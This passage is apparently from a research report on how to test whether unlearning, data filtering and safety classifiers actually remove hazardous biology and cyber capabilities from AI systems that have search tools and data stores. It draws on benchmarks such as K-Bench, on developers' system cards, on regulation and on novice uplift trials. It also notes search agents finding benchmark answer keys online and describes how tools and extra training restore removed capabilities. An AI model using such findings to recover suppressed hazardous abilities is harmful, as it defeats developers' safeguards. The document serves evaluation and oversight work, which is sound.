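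A thief who stole a filtered model would have to supply the missing knowledge through documents or further training. That could be slow for a model like O'Brien and colleagues', and much quicker for one that had only gone through unlearning. The protection against theft also depends on which copies the company keeps. A company that kept the original model for approved researchers, as Li and colleagues suggested, would have to guard that model's weights as carefully as Anthropic has to guard Fable 5's.

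## How can the capability of the whole system be measured?

Testing the system with its parts connected is the only way to find out what it can still do, whether the developer relies on unlearning, a locked store or a classifier. One such test isn't enough, because the system can fail for reasons unrelated to the removal or succeed without using the part the developer changed. A careful evaluator therefore states the access boundary, runs four tests that differ in one respect at a time, traces the answers to their sources, and repeats the process when a part changes.

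### The procedure

A useful access boundary specifies the models and their versions, the stores and their contents, the tools, the sites a search tool may open, and how long the system may work on each question. The search conditions can be specified precisely, as Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) show in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. They gave the same questions to three Perplexity search agents under five conditions: normal search, no search, search with one site blocked, search of that site only, and search limited to pages older than the questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test across many subjects, one agent's score roughly tripled when it could search, so its score means little without the search condition. The age limit was imperfect because the filter relied on page dates, which some pages lacked.

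The evaluator also has to check that the stores contain the facts in the forget set. AUBench left this unclear, so its results are hard to interpret.

The four tests run the original model and the altered model, each on its own and inside the system. The table shows the results for the made-up system described earlier, in which either the weights or a store can supply an answer.

| | Model alone | Model inside the system |
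|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 60% | 88% |
| Altered model | 5% | 71.5% |

Unlearning lowers the component's score from 60% to 5% and the system's score from 88% to 71.5%. The developer usually wants to know the effect on the system. In the bottom row, the rise from 5% to 71.5% measures how much capability the store restores. The top row is a check on the store and its search program. If connecting them didn't help the untouched model, a low score for the altered model in the system might only mean that the search doesn't work.

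Comparing 60% with 71.5% would suggest that unlearning made the model more capable, because that comparison changes two things at once.

The evaluator fills in the same table for the retain set. If those scores fall as far as the forget scores, the change has damaged the system generally. Where possible, the evaluator also runs the agent with its tools switched off, as Chen and colleagues did, and tests a model that never saw the forgotten material to find the score that guessing produces.

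### Tracing the answers

A system with a search tool can give a correct answer that didn't come from the search. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports on the tests behind *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark that keeps its questions recent. In those tests, without any tools, one model solved 44.5% of BrowseComp, an older benchmark meant to measure web browsing, and another solved 62% of the Chinese version.

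To trace an answer, the evaluator searches the run's log for the point where the information first appears. Other models can do much of this reading. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gives several reviewer models the full transcript, including every tool call and its result, together with the intended solution. Each reviewer rates its confidence from 1 to 10 and lists the messages that support its judgement. In its published results, CAISI counted a detection when the average confidence was at least 5.

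A log shows that a text was in the model's input, but the model may not have needed it. Removing the text and rerunning the question is a stronger test. When Anthropic checked the BrowseComp results of a group of agents running Claude Opus 4.6, its software flagged 11 questions that the agents had solved in an unintended way. Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those questions, and 8 of the 11 answers were still correct. The overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For a store, the equivalent test is to delete the record or switch off lookups, as Raeesi and Roed did.

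### K-Bench

*K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed published test of this kind, a benchmark built around an agent. It uses 5,000 invented people, each with a date of birth, an address, an occupation and an employer, and 1,000 of them form the forget set. Each experiment puts the facts about those 1,000 in only one place, so a leaked fact can have only one origin. That place is the model's weights, its prompt, a store of text passages, or a database that the agent queries by name.

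The agent writes down its reasoning as it works and has up to six rounds to answer. Yu and colleagues look for the secret in six places in the record of the run:

- the written reasoning
- what the agent typed into its tools
- that same text together with what the tools returned
- the retrieved passages
- the final answer
- a summary that they ask for afterwards

A question counts as leaked if the secret is in any of these places. Over $N$ questions, the leak rate is

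$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{q}\max_{c}\,\ell_c(q)$$

where $\ell_c(q)$ is 1 if place $c$ contains the secret that question $q$ asks for, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that produces nothing usable would have a perfect leak rate of zero. The benchmark's main score, the K-Score, therefore multiplies three factors:

$$K = (1 - F)\,(1 - |\Delta_R|)\,(1 - \Delta_B)$$

$F$ is the leak rate on the forget set, with credit for partial leaks. $\Delta_R$ is the change in the same rate on the retain set, where the agent should still give the facts. $\Delta_B$ is the increase in the share of runs that break down without a proper answer. One method, ECO, replaces a forgotten person's name with noise before the model reads the question. With Llama-3.1-8B and the database, it lowered exact leaks from 85.5% to zero, but the share of broken runs rose from 9% to 73%. This increase made the last factor 0.36, so ECO scored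 only 0.345.

An agent's K-Score needs to be compared with the untouched agent's score. Llama with the secrets in its prompt scores 0.693 before any attempt to make it forget, because it seldom reveals them. A high score also doesn't prove that the secrets were removed. With the secrets in the weights of another model, Mistral-7B, ECO scored 0.911, although it doesn't change the weights and the secrets were all still there. A model that had never trained on the forgotten people scored 0.871. Yu and colleagues also told ECO which questions were about people in the forget set, an advantage that a deployed version would lack.

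### What K-Bench found

The table shows how often the untouched Llama agent leaked a secret.

| Where the secret was | Leaked in the final answer | Leaked in any of the six places |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 15.2% | 68.2% |
| Prompt | 19.2% | 22.3% |
| Text passages | 20.3% | 60.2% |
| Database | 83.2% | 85.5% |

Yu and colleagues stress that tests in the style of TOFU and MUSE, which check only a model's answers, found no leakage when the secret was in the prompt or a store, while the agent leaked it on 22% to 86% of questions. The TOFU and MUSE questions went to the bare model, which had no way to know the answer without the prompt or store that held the secret. The comparison shows that testing a model alone can't rule out leaks from the prompt and stores around it. It doesn't measure how well unlearning works, because these runs involved no unlearning.

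Connecting the parts and reading only the final answers, rather than all six places, would also have revealed most of the gap, with leaks on 19%, 20% and 83% of questions. The extra places made a large difference only for the text passages and the weights. For the weights, the whole increase came from the summary, which the model writes in response to a separate prompt. Because 45% of the agent's runs had broken down, the summary was partly a second chance to ask the question.

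Yu and colleagues then tried 20 published unlearning methods, nearly all of which edit the weights, on secrets held in the weights of three models. None demonstrably removed the secret. In 32 of the 60 combinations of method and model, at least half the runs on the forget set or the retain set broke down. The best scores were 0.763 for FLAT on Llama, 0.726 for RMU on Mistral and 0.743 for LoKU on Qwen3.5-9B. On Llama, FLAT, which trains a model to refuse, stopped every exact leak in all six places, even when the experimenters reworded the questions, but it kept only 73% of the untouched agent's ability to answer retain questions. On Mistral, every FLAT run broke down.

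"Demonstrably" matters here because testing outputs can't show whether a capability was removed or only suppressed. The comparison also put the methods at a disadvantage. It gave them all the same number of passes through the data, without tuning for each, and ten of the implementations departed from the published versions. The training used plain questions and answers, which can make a model forget how to behave as an agent. Llama's agent already broke down on about half of the forget questions before any method was applied, so one method counted as a failure after raising that rate by 2.5 percentage points. But Yu and colleagues had taught the models these secrets in a short extra round of training, which probably made the secrets easier to remove, as with TOFU.

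### Is a returned record a leak?

When the agent looks up a secret that is in the database, the tool returns the record, and K-Bench counts this as a leak whatever the agent then does with it. The count therefore measures whether the database holds the record and whether the agent can find it. Changing the model's weights could reduce the count only by making the agent worse at using its tools.

With Llama and the database, StaR, a method that filters an agent's reasoning, cut leaks in the final answer from 83.2% to 46.3%. The t
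 results contained the secret 85.5% of the time before the filter and 85.7% after. The filter therefore didn't move the secret into the tool results, although Yu and colleagues say that it "migrates" there. StaR reduced leaks to users who see only the final answer, but not to anyone who can read the whole log.

For privacy, K-Bench's count is often the right one. A person who asks a company to erase their address wants it gone from the database too, and if a tool returns the address, it is still there. The remedy is to delete the record, and further unlearning would not help. If the company is entitled to keep the record, it matters who can read the logs. It also matters who can read the model's visible reasoning. Yu and colleagues also tested eight models that companies serve over the internet, six of which return their reasoning. When the secret was in the prompt, that reasoning contained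 it on 75% to 100% of questions.

K-Bench can also miss a privacy failure, because it checks only for the fact the question asked about. When ECO scrambled a name, the agent often looked up someone else and gave that person's actual record from the invented data. The benchmark counts this as successful forgetting. Some of these other people were also in the forget set, and counting their leaked records roughly doubles ECO's partial-credit leak rate in the two stores, to between 0.11 and 0.16.

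A publisher who objects to a system reproducing its books mainly cares about the text that reaches users, so the evaluator should count long quotations in the final answer but not passages that the agent read and summarised in its own words. A test of outputs can't settle whether the company may keep a copy of the book in its data store.

Neither count is an adequate measure of a hazardous capability. A system may quote a document but be unable to carry out what it describes, or it may use the document to complete a task without quoting it. If the document is on the public web, its appearance in a tool result shows only that the search tool works. The evaluator needs to score whether the system can complete the hazardous task or a harmless substitute for it.

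An evaluator can serve all three purposes by recording separately whether a source returned the information, whether the agent passed it on, and whether the agent completed the task. K-Bench reports results for each of its six places separately, so readers can already count the first two.

### Broken answers and misleading scores

A broken agent can easily be mistaken for one that has forgotten, as a control experiment by Yu and colleagues shows. They added a small module, trained without the forget set, to Llama and put the secrets in the prompt or a store. The module disrupted the agent's format so badly that 92.8% of runs ended in an error, and the leak rate was zero wherever the secrets were placed. Any report of a low forget score should therefore also give the share of empty, garbled and unfinished answers.

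A different problem with scores based on word overlap is that they can give credit to wrong answers. On K-Bench's partial-credit measure, even a model that never trained on the forgotten people scores about 0.07, because its wrong answers share some words or formatting with the right ones. Even a perfect removal would therefore not bring the score to zero. Word overlap also doesn't account for meaning. Under the measure that Chen and colleagues used for RWKU, the reply "He was not born in Portland, Maine" would get full marks if the correct answer were "Portland, Maine".

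Multiple-choice questions can mislead in two ways. A model may pick the right option from clues in the wording, as O'Brien and colleagues found, or it may recognise an answer that it can no longer produce. After gradient ascent, Llama's score on a free-recall test of K-Bench's secrets fell from 78% to 0.3%, and the model was useless for other tasks too. It still chose the right option 59% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. After NPO, free recall fell to 52%, but multiple choice fell only to 95%.

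For a composite system, recognizing a correct answer may matter more than producing one, because a search tool can give the model candidate answers to choose from. Asking each question in both multiple-choice and open-ended form would show the difference between the two abilities. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that safety scores can depend on the question format, and it reports that no major evaluation standard requires testing both formats.

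### Agents that find the benchmark online

Many benchmarks are public, so an agent with web search may find the questions and their answers. Han and colleagues tested three agents, which found a copy of Humanity's Last Exam on the hosting site Hugging Face while answering about 3.4% of its questions. Blocking the site lowered accuracy on the affected questions by about 15% across the benchmarks they tested. This would lower an overall score by roughly half a percentage point, though other sites may also have held copies.

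Older benchmarks leak more. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, tested the agent Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical questions. For MedMCQA, a set drawn from Indian entrance examinations, the agent retrieved the answer along with the question in nearly a quarter of cases. Its accuracy rose from 19% just before it found such a page to 79% just after. The researchers estimate that leaks raised overall scores by up to 4%.

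We can't tell how much the score is inflated from the share of questions whose answers leaked. For 60 of 100 questions from another medical set, Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer. It scored 99% with search and 97% without search, so the leaks can't have added much. Hamin and Edelman (2025) searched CAISI's logs of a cybersecurity benchmark and found that agents had solved the task with answers from the internet in at least 0.3% of runs.

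A removal test is meant to measure recovery, such as finding a forgotten fact in an encyclopedia. The evaluator has to separate this from finding an answer key, which is an artefact because a real user's question doesn't come with one. The distinction isn't always clear, because an article that gave rise to a question is also a legitimate source for answering it. Valyu, an agent that seems to search mainly curated sources such as the PubMed database, found no leaked answers for the 100 medical questions. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles, Wang and colleagues counted leaks on 78% of questions.

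TOFU is a particularly poor choice for an agent with open web access. Its questions are about invented writers, so web pages that mention them are probably copies or discussions of the benchmark. Wang and colleagues recommend a closed collection of documents that every agent searches. The evaluator can then add pages that contain the forgotten facts and leave out the answer keys. The collection also stays the same between tests, unlike the web.

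### Weak tools and short budgets

An agent can also look less capable than it is because the evaluators set it up badly. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform at its best, and it can affect results more than the removal under test. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites results in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 33% of a set of real software bugs with little elicitation and 62.2% with more. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which simply installing some missing software packages raised performance by 10%. In another test, the agent's own instructions encouraged it to return as much as possible, which conflicted with the benchmark's instruction to abstain when appropriate.

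Token limits have a similar effect. In *More compute, more capability* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) varied the number of tokens that agents could use on each task. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's short cybersecurity tasks only with 10 million tokens or more. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million also let the best models complete longer cybersecurity tasks. With the lower limit, they could complete tasks that would take a skilled person about 2 hours 80% of the time. With the higher limit, they could do the same for tasks that would take about 14 hours. More tokens helped little on a set of health questions, probably because the agents had no good way to check their work.

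Weak elicitation lowers the scores in the system column of the two-by-two table and narrows the gap between them. Suppose a short limit stops the made-up system on half of the questions, whichever model it uses. The untouched system then scores 44% instead of 88%, and the altered one about 36% instead of 71.5%. The altered system looks half as capable as it is, and the benefit of the removal also appears to halve, from 16.5 points to about 8. The limit may lower the altered system's score even more, because its model has to search for what it no longer recalls and therefore needs more steps.

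The evaluator can raise the limit until the scores stop rising. The evaluator can also put the relevant documents directly into the model's input, as in *MemCut*, to see what the system could do with a better search tool.

### When a part changes

A result applies to one combination of parts and can carry over badly to another, as the K-Bench data indicate. Yu and colleagues compared six unlearning methods on three models, with three repetitions. The choice of method explained 64% of the variation in the K-Score, and another 24% came from methods working better on some models than on others. The methods that did very badly on one model mostly did badly on all three, but the best method was different for each model. A company that replaces its language model therefore can't assume that the method it used on the old one will work on the new one. A system with stores and tools also needs a new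 test after an update to its document collection or search program.

The evaluator then has to decide whether a change in score reflects a real change in capability. When Yu and colleagues ran 36 of their retrieval tests twice with the same settings, the leak rate differed by up to 4 percentage points and the share of broken runs by up to 11. Changes smaller than these could be due to chance.

Using the same questions before and after makes real changes easier to detect. Yu and colleagues use McNemar's test, which counts only the questions whose outcome changed. Suppose 30 of 600 questions went from leaking to not leaking and 12 went the other way. The leak rate fell by 3 percentage points. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time, so the improvement is probably real, though small.

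## Do developers and regulators test the model or the system?

Repeating a test whenever a part changes takes time and money, and someone has to be responsible for it. At present, the company that trains a language model runs most of the tests for dangerous capabilities before release and publishes the results in a system card or similar report. These reports assess the model, but many of their tests involve a small composite system because the model uses tools.

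### Tools in the developers' own tests

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes what the model could use in its biology and cybersecurity tests and what the testers varied.

| Test | What the model could use | What the testers varied |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises with biology and chemistry experts | Web search and research tools | In one exercise, whether a team included specialists in the subject; the tools stayed the same |
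| Predicting and designing RNA sequences | A graphics processor and scientific programming libraries | Whether the model saw reports on earlier attempts |
| Predicting whether a harmless virus's shell assembles | The same kind of equipment, without internet access | Whether it also had ESM-2, public sequences, or neither |
| ExploitBench, on known flaws in a browser component | The flawed software and up to 300 turns | Whether a prompt told it to keep trying when it stopped early |
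| ExploitGym, on known flaws in many programs | Source code and a place to run it | Two hours or six |

None of these tests compares the same model with and without web search, so they can't fill in the two-by-two table for a search tool. The virus-shell test comes closest, because it adds and withdraws a specialist model. But Anthropic sets the warning level in the condition without the specialist, and counts the result as notable if the language model's own reasoning beats a simple use of ESM-2. A model that reasoned badly alone but did very well with ESM-2 would stay below the warning level. Mythos 5.1 exceeded the warning level anyway, so the choice made no difference in this case.

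The exercises with experts resemble real use more closely. Experts rated the help they received from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4. The biology experts' median rating was 2, meaning help that saves an expert meaningful time. Because the model could search the web, the rating applies to the model and its tools together and doesn't isolate the help that came from the model's weights.

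Anthropic doesn't always separate the model from the system. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card for the next version, Mythos 5.2, on an exercise that gave teams 16 hours for a scientific planning task. The teams reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic traced to "specific product surfaces and tool use" and not necessarily to the model. A clumsy interface can therefore lower a result that Anthropic uses to judge the model. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what result would have crossed its next biology threshold.

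Anthropic ran its cybersecurity tests on Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards switched off. It reported no such results for Fable 5.1, which has the same weights. Instead, it inferred that Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like its fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, because the classifiers had fired consistently across all the tests. This inference from the parts to the whole system is sound for requests that resemble the tests. It does not cover requests the classifiers miss, which Anthropic examines separately.

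OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity, which means that "with the right tools and access" it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Because this description includes tools, it is a claim about a system that contains Astra. The same weights could not do this without a way to run programs.

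Developers differ in how much they disclose about their test set-ups. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares their published cyber tests. Its entry for one developer records the test environment, including whether the model could run commands and Python programs, while its entry for another lists threat modelling and how the challenges were built. Unless a developer reports which tools the model had, a reader can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or missing tools.

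Outside testers face a similar problem with safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the OpenAI model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and properly answered 99% of safe ones. The best performers refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts, which SecureBio attributes to safeguards in both the model and the system around it. These scores measure willingness to answer, and two scores are comparable only if the testers left the same safeguards on.

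### A worst-case test with web browsing

OpenAI had a particular reason to test its gpt-oss models with tools before releasing them in August 2025, because anyone could retrain the models and connect them to anything once the weights were public. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how dangerous a well-resourced person could make the models.

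OpenAI trained gpt-oss further to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, the model practised on relevant tasks while it could browse the web. For cybersecurity, it worked as an agent that wrote and ran code, and practised on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI therefore tested the weights, the tools and the extra training in combination.

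Wallace and colleagues compared these versions with OpenAI's closed-weight o3 and with other developers' open-weight models. The strengthened gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already placed below its High level in both fields. Compared with the other open-weight models, it seemed to add slightly to the biology capabilities already available, without substantially advancing the frontier. OpenAI's internal safety advisers agreed that even the strengthened model fell short of High, and the findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

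According to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, existing open-weight models came close to the strengthened version on most of the biology tests without any such training. The comparison therefore probably overstates how much gpt-oss adds to what open models could already do.

OpenAI had filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data for gpt-oss, using filters it had developed for an earlier model. The worst-case test therefore examined a filtered model with a search tool, a combination that O'Brien and colleagues could only approximate by giving their models an abstract. The test supports a conclusion about how dangerous the finished model was in 2025. It doesn't show whether filtering reduced that danger, because OpenAI didn't publish an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data.

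Nobody can recall published weights, so a decision to release them can't be revised, but the comparison models and search tools keep changing. If someone connects gpt-oss to a much better research agent, the 2025 result no longer describes the combined system.

### Claims that a model has less of a capability

Claude Opus 4.7 was the first model Anthropic released after limiting a stronger one, Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of that model's hacking ability. ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying that while training Opus 4.7 it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", meaning to lower cyber capabilities more than others. Anthropic added that the model's cyber capabilities were "not as advanced" as those of Mythos.

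The second statement doesn't show that the effort worked. The two are different models, so Opus 4.7 might have been weaker at hacking even if Anthropic hadn't tried to reduce that ability. To measure the effect, Anthropic would have to compare Opus 4.7 with a version trained the same way but without the attempted reduction, and test both as agents with tools.

Anthropic made a more modest claim for later models. Its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 calls it a general-purpose model "not specifically trained for cyber tasks", and the card for Claude Sonnet 5 makes a similar statement. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes the model's weaker performance in cybersecurity and biology partly to Anthropic avoiding relevant training. Unlike data filtering, leaving out this training aims to limit skill more than knowledge, since the model may still have read a great deal about the subject.

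Anthropic checked Opus 5 on five cyber benchmarks, and the UK's AISI tested it on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. The benchmarks give the model software to inspect and run, so the check did include tools of that kind. Three of Anthropic's models later took two of these tests under the same conditions:

| Model | Runs that found at least a crash in open-source software | Targets with full control in the same test | Working exploits for known Firefox flaws |
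|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 | 52.4% |
| Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 | 88.4% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 | 98.0% |

As an agent with tools, Opus 5 was as good as the Mythos models at finding flaws but much worse at turning them into working attacks. A system that used Opus 5 to find flaws and another component for the later steps would not necessarily have this weakness.

The weakness also didn't last in that line of models. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, two months after Opus 5, and it matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test Anthropic reported. A company that chose Opus 5 partly for its limited hacking ability would have lost that protection by upgrading, unless the new model's safeguards made up for it.

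In none of these cases did Anthropic publish the two-by-two comparison that a removal claim needs.

### What the rules count as the thing tested

Developers' own frameworks set levels of capability at which they promise stronger safeguards. Their wording varies on what has to reach the level.

| Document | What reaches the level | How tools come in |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on the Critical cyber level | A model | The model's abilities given suitable tools and access |
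| OpenAI on ChatGPT agent | A launch | The product included a terminal and links to users' files |
| Google DeepMind's framework, version 3 | Models or systems | The definition then turns to the capabilities a model must possess |
| Anthropic's policy on novel weapons | A model | What a well-resourced team could accomplish by using it |

In its account of Astra's cyber capabilities, OpenAI writes that "a model meets the Critical threshold" under certain conditions. In 2025 it had used different language for ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse, use a terminal and read from applications such as Google Drive. OpenAI chose to "treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The decision covered the product, although the threshold's definition still referred to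 the model.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* refers to both models and systems. The September 2025 version defines critical levels as those at which "frontier AI models or systems" may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, but it derives each level from the smallest set of capabilities "a model must possess" to cause that harm. This method resembles a search for cut sets, and it would work better if it also listed what the model's tools must be able to do. According to the outside summary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, version 3.1 replaced this text in April 2026 and kept levels for biology and cybersecurity. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) labels its biology and chemistry domain "information risks", and information is the part of a capability that a search tool can most easily replace.

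European law also starts from the model. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets out a voluntary way to meet them. The chapter states that it concerns models, not systems, but providers who follow it should also take account of the software into which others may reasonably be expected to integrate the model. Their tests should use tools and agent software equivalent to those in the expected use, and should match what a realistic misuser could get out of the model. The chapter lists access to tools, including other AI models, among the possible sources of risk.

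A provider that followed the code closely would test an unlearned model with web search if it expected customers to use the two together. It would not have to test every customer's system. Under the code, the provider judges which integrations are foreseeable, and it could easily overlook a specialised laboratory tool.

A June 2026 US executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release (Lawfare, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*). OpenAI showed the government its plans and GPT-5.6's capabilities before launch and, at the government's request, first released the model to a small group of trusted partners. By November the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework, according to The Information (2026). Outsiders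 therefore can't determine whether officials examine a bare model, an agent or the finished product.

AISI is a research body without regulatory powers, and it tests models before release by agreement with developers. Its tests are closer to system testing than those agreements might suggest, because it runs models as agents on simulated networks and varies their token limits, which had a large effect on their cyber results. But the agents and networks are AISI's own, so the results apply to a developer's model inside AISI's test system, not to the product customers buy.

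### When someone adds a part

A drug company might take a language model from which the developer has removed some knowledge of hazardous biology, and connect it to the company's private library and a new protein design model. The combination might restore what the developer removed, which raises the question of who has to check for this.

When a developer adds components to its own model, it may extend the model's existing documentation to cover them. OpenAI published the Astra system card on 3 September 2026. On 29 September it added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, although the model's weights had not changed in a way that called for a new card.

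The drug company, by contrast, would not normally count as a provider of the general-purpose model. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes a provider of it only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Connecting a library and a specialist model involves no training. The company would be the provider of an AI system, but the Act's strictest duties for systems depend on uses such as recruitment or on certain regulated products. Regaining a hazardous capability doesn't automatically make a research assistant subject to those duties.

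The original developer keeps some responsibility. Under the code, it must update its report to the EU's AI Office if it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because the model has gained access to additional tools. For its most capable models, it must generally update the report at least every six months. But it can only report changes it knows about. It might notice an important new protein model that scientists are discussing, and is much less likely to hear about a customer's private library.

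Anthropic's policy follows the same pattern. It publishes a system card with each new model and, at intervals, a risk report covering all its models. The report published in August 2026 described the situation as of 15 July. A specialist model that another company released on 16 July would trigger neither document, though the next report could take it into account. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which also applies to Anthropic, requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Adding new tools around an unmodified model doesn't obviously count as either.

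When a third party releases a specialist model, no one has a clear and immediate duty to retest the systems that could use it. The gap is wider for models with published weights, because the original developer often can't find out who runs them.

### Which should they test?

A model is convenient to test because one company trained it, can delay its release, and can be held accountable for the result. Its weights stay the same, so another laboratory can repeat the test. People could build far too many systems around the model to test them all, since 20 optional tools alone allow more than a million combinations. Tests for biological weapons also need experts and secure handling, and asking thousands of downstream companies to run them would spread the sensitive material in the tests.

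A developer can cover many of the systems built on its model by testing the model with safeguards off, strong tools and plenty of time. If the model can't complete a task under those conditions, a weaker agent built on it probably can't either. The gpt-oss study relied on this reasoning, which is the best argument for regulating the model rather than the whole system.

The developer's test is a poor guide to a system that contains something the test lacked. On ExploitBench, just prompting Mythos 5.1 to continue raised its average from 11.80 to 12.61 of 16 steps. A specialist model or a private library could make a larger difference, while a product's filters could make the developer's result far too pessimistic. Anthropic found that better prompting and agent software partly corrected Mythos 5.1's scientific failings, but not its gaps in knowledge and ideas. Those gaps counted heavily in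 Anthropic's decision that the model couldn't replace rare weapons experts. A well-chosen library might fill some of the gaps in knowledge, and only the company that owns the library knows its contents.

The two kinds of test can be combined. The developer would test the model with a stated set of tools, including search, and publish the access boundary with the result. A company that stays inside the boundary could rely on that result. A company that adds a part outside the boundary, such as a protein design model or an unpublished collection, would have to ask whether the part could replace something the developer had removed or found missing, and run a test if so. In sensitive fields, it could hand that test to the developer or to a body such as AISI. For this to work, developers would have to describe tools in system cards as precisely as they now report scores, and companies would have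 to tell someone what they had connected to the model.

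## What does removal achieve if the information can still be looked up?

Even a thorough test of a system measures only what the system can do, not how much it adds to what its users could do without it. For example, a model made to unlearn Harry Potter can still name his friends if it has a search engine, but so can anyone with a web browser.

There is a strong case against removing hazardous information from a model's weights. If the information is on the public web, the system and the person using it can both still look it up, and honest researchers get a worse model. If it isn't on the public web, the model probably never learned it, so there is nothing to remove.

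O'Brien and colleagues, who trained the Deep Ignorance models on filtered data, reverse the first half of this argument in a footnote. They write that if a search tool can supply what a filtered model lacks, the model probably offers little uplift, because people could use the search tool themselves. Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with an AI system than with the other means available. On this view, it isn't very dangerous for a filtered model to regain a capability by searching, because its user already had that capability.

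Both arguments hold only if the model does nothing more than fetch information. If it also plans the work, explains the documents and notices mistakes, it gives a novice help that a browser can't. A filtered model with a search tool might still provide that help, and removal would then fail in the cases where it matters most.

A trial with three groups could separate these possibilities. Let $s_I$ be the share of people who complete a task with the internet alone, $s_F$ the share who do so with the internet and a filtered model, and $s_M$ the share with the internet and an intact model. Then

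$$s_M - s_I = (s_M - s_F) + (s_F - s_I)$$

The left side is the intact model's uplift. The first difference on the right is the part that removal takes away, and the second is the part that survives. If the three groups succeed 10%, 11% and 12% of the time, removal achieves little because the intact model hardly helped. If the rates are 10%, 28% and 30%, removal also achieves little, but the filtered model is still dangerous. Removal achieves most of what its developer hoped only if the rates are like 10%, 12% and 30%.

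The main trials of 2025 and 2026 had no middle group. They measured the total uplift and gave some clues about where it came from.

### Novices with and without a model

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, which took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and is used in gene therapy. Participants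 received no protocols or technical help, and the people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on computer-based biology tasks, using eight sets of questions and exercises. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without language models. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program, and most of them did a single task under one randomly assigned condition.

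| Study and task | Internet alone | Internet and models | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, all three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% succeeded | 5.2% succeeded | Ratio of success rates 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Hong and colleagues, growing cells | 55.3% succeeded | 68.8% succeeded | P = 0.059 |
| Zhang and colleagues, all computer tasks | About 5% accuracy | Over 17% accuracy | Odds ratio 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
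| Zhang and colleagues, a design task with the key paper supplied | Average score 0.58 | Average score 0.53 | No clear difference |

The first row is based on nine successes, five without models and four with them. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They later pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore weak evidence that models don't help, but fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't make novices many times more likely to succeed.

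That surprised many people. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that OpenAI's o3 had already beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices' accuracy rose a little more than threefold with models, which is a large gain. The paper's description of them as "4.16× more accurate" uses a ratio of odds, not of accuracy. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) infers that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work.

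### Facts, plans and corrections

The comparison groups in both trials had internet access, so any gain from the models is one that internet access alone didn't provide. On the computer tasks, at least, the system could do some things the person couldn't. But removal mainly takes away facts, so its value depends on whether the gain came from facts, planning or troubleshooting.

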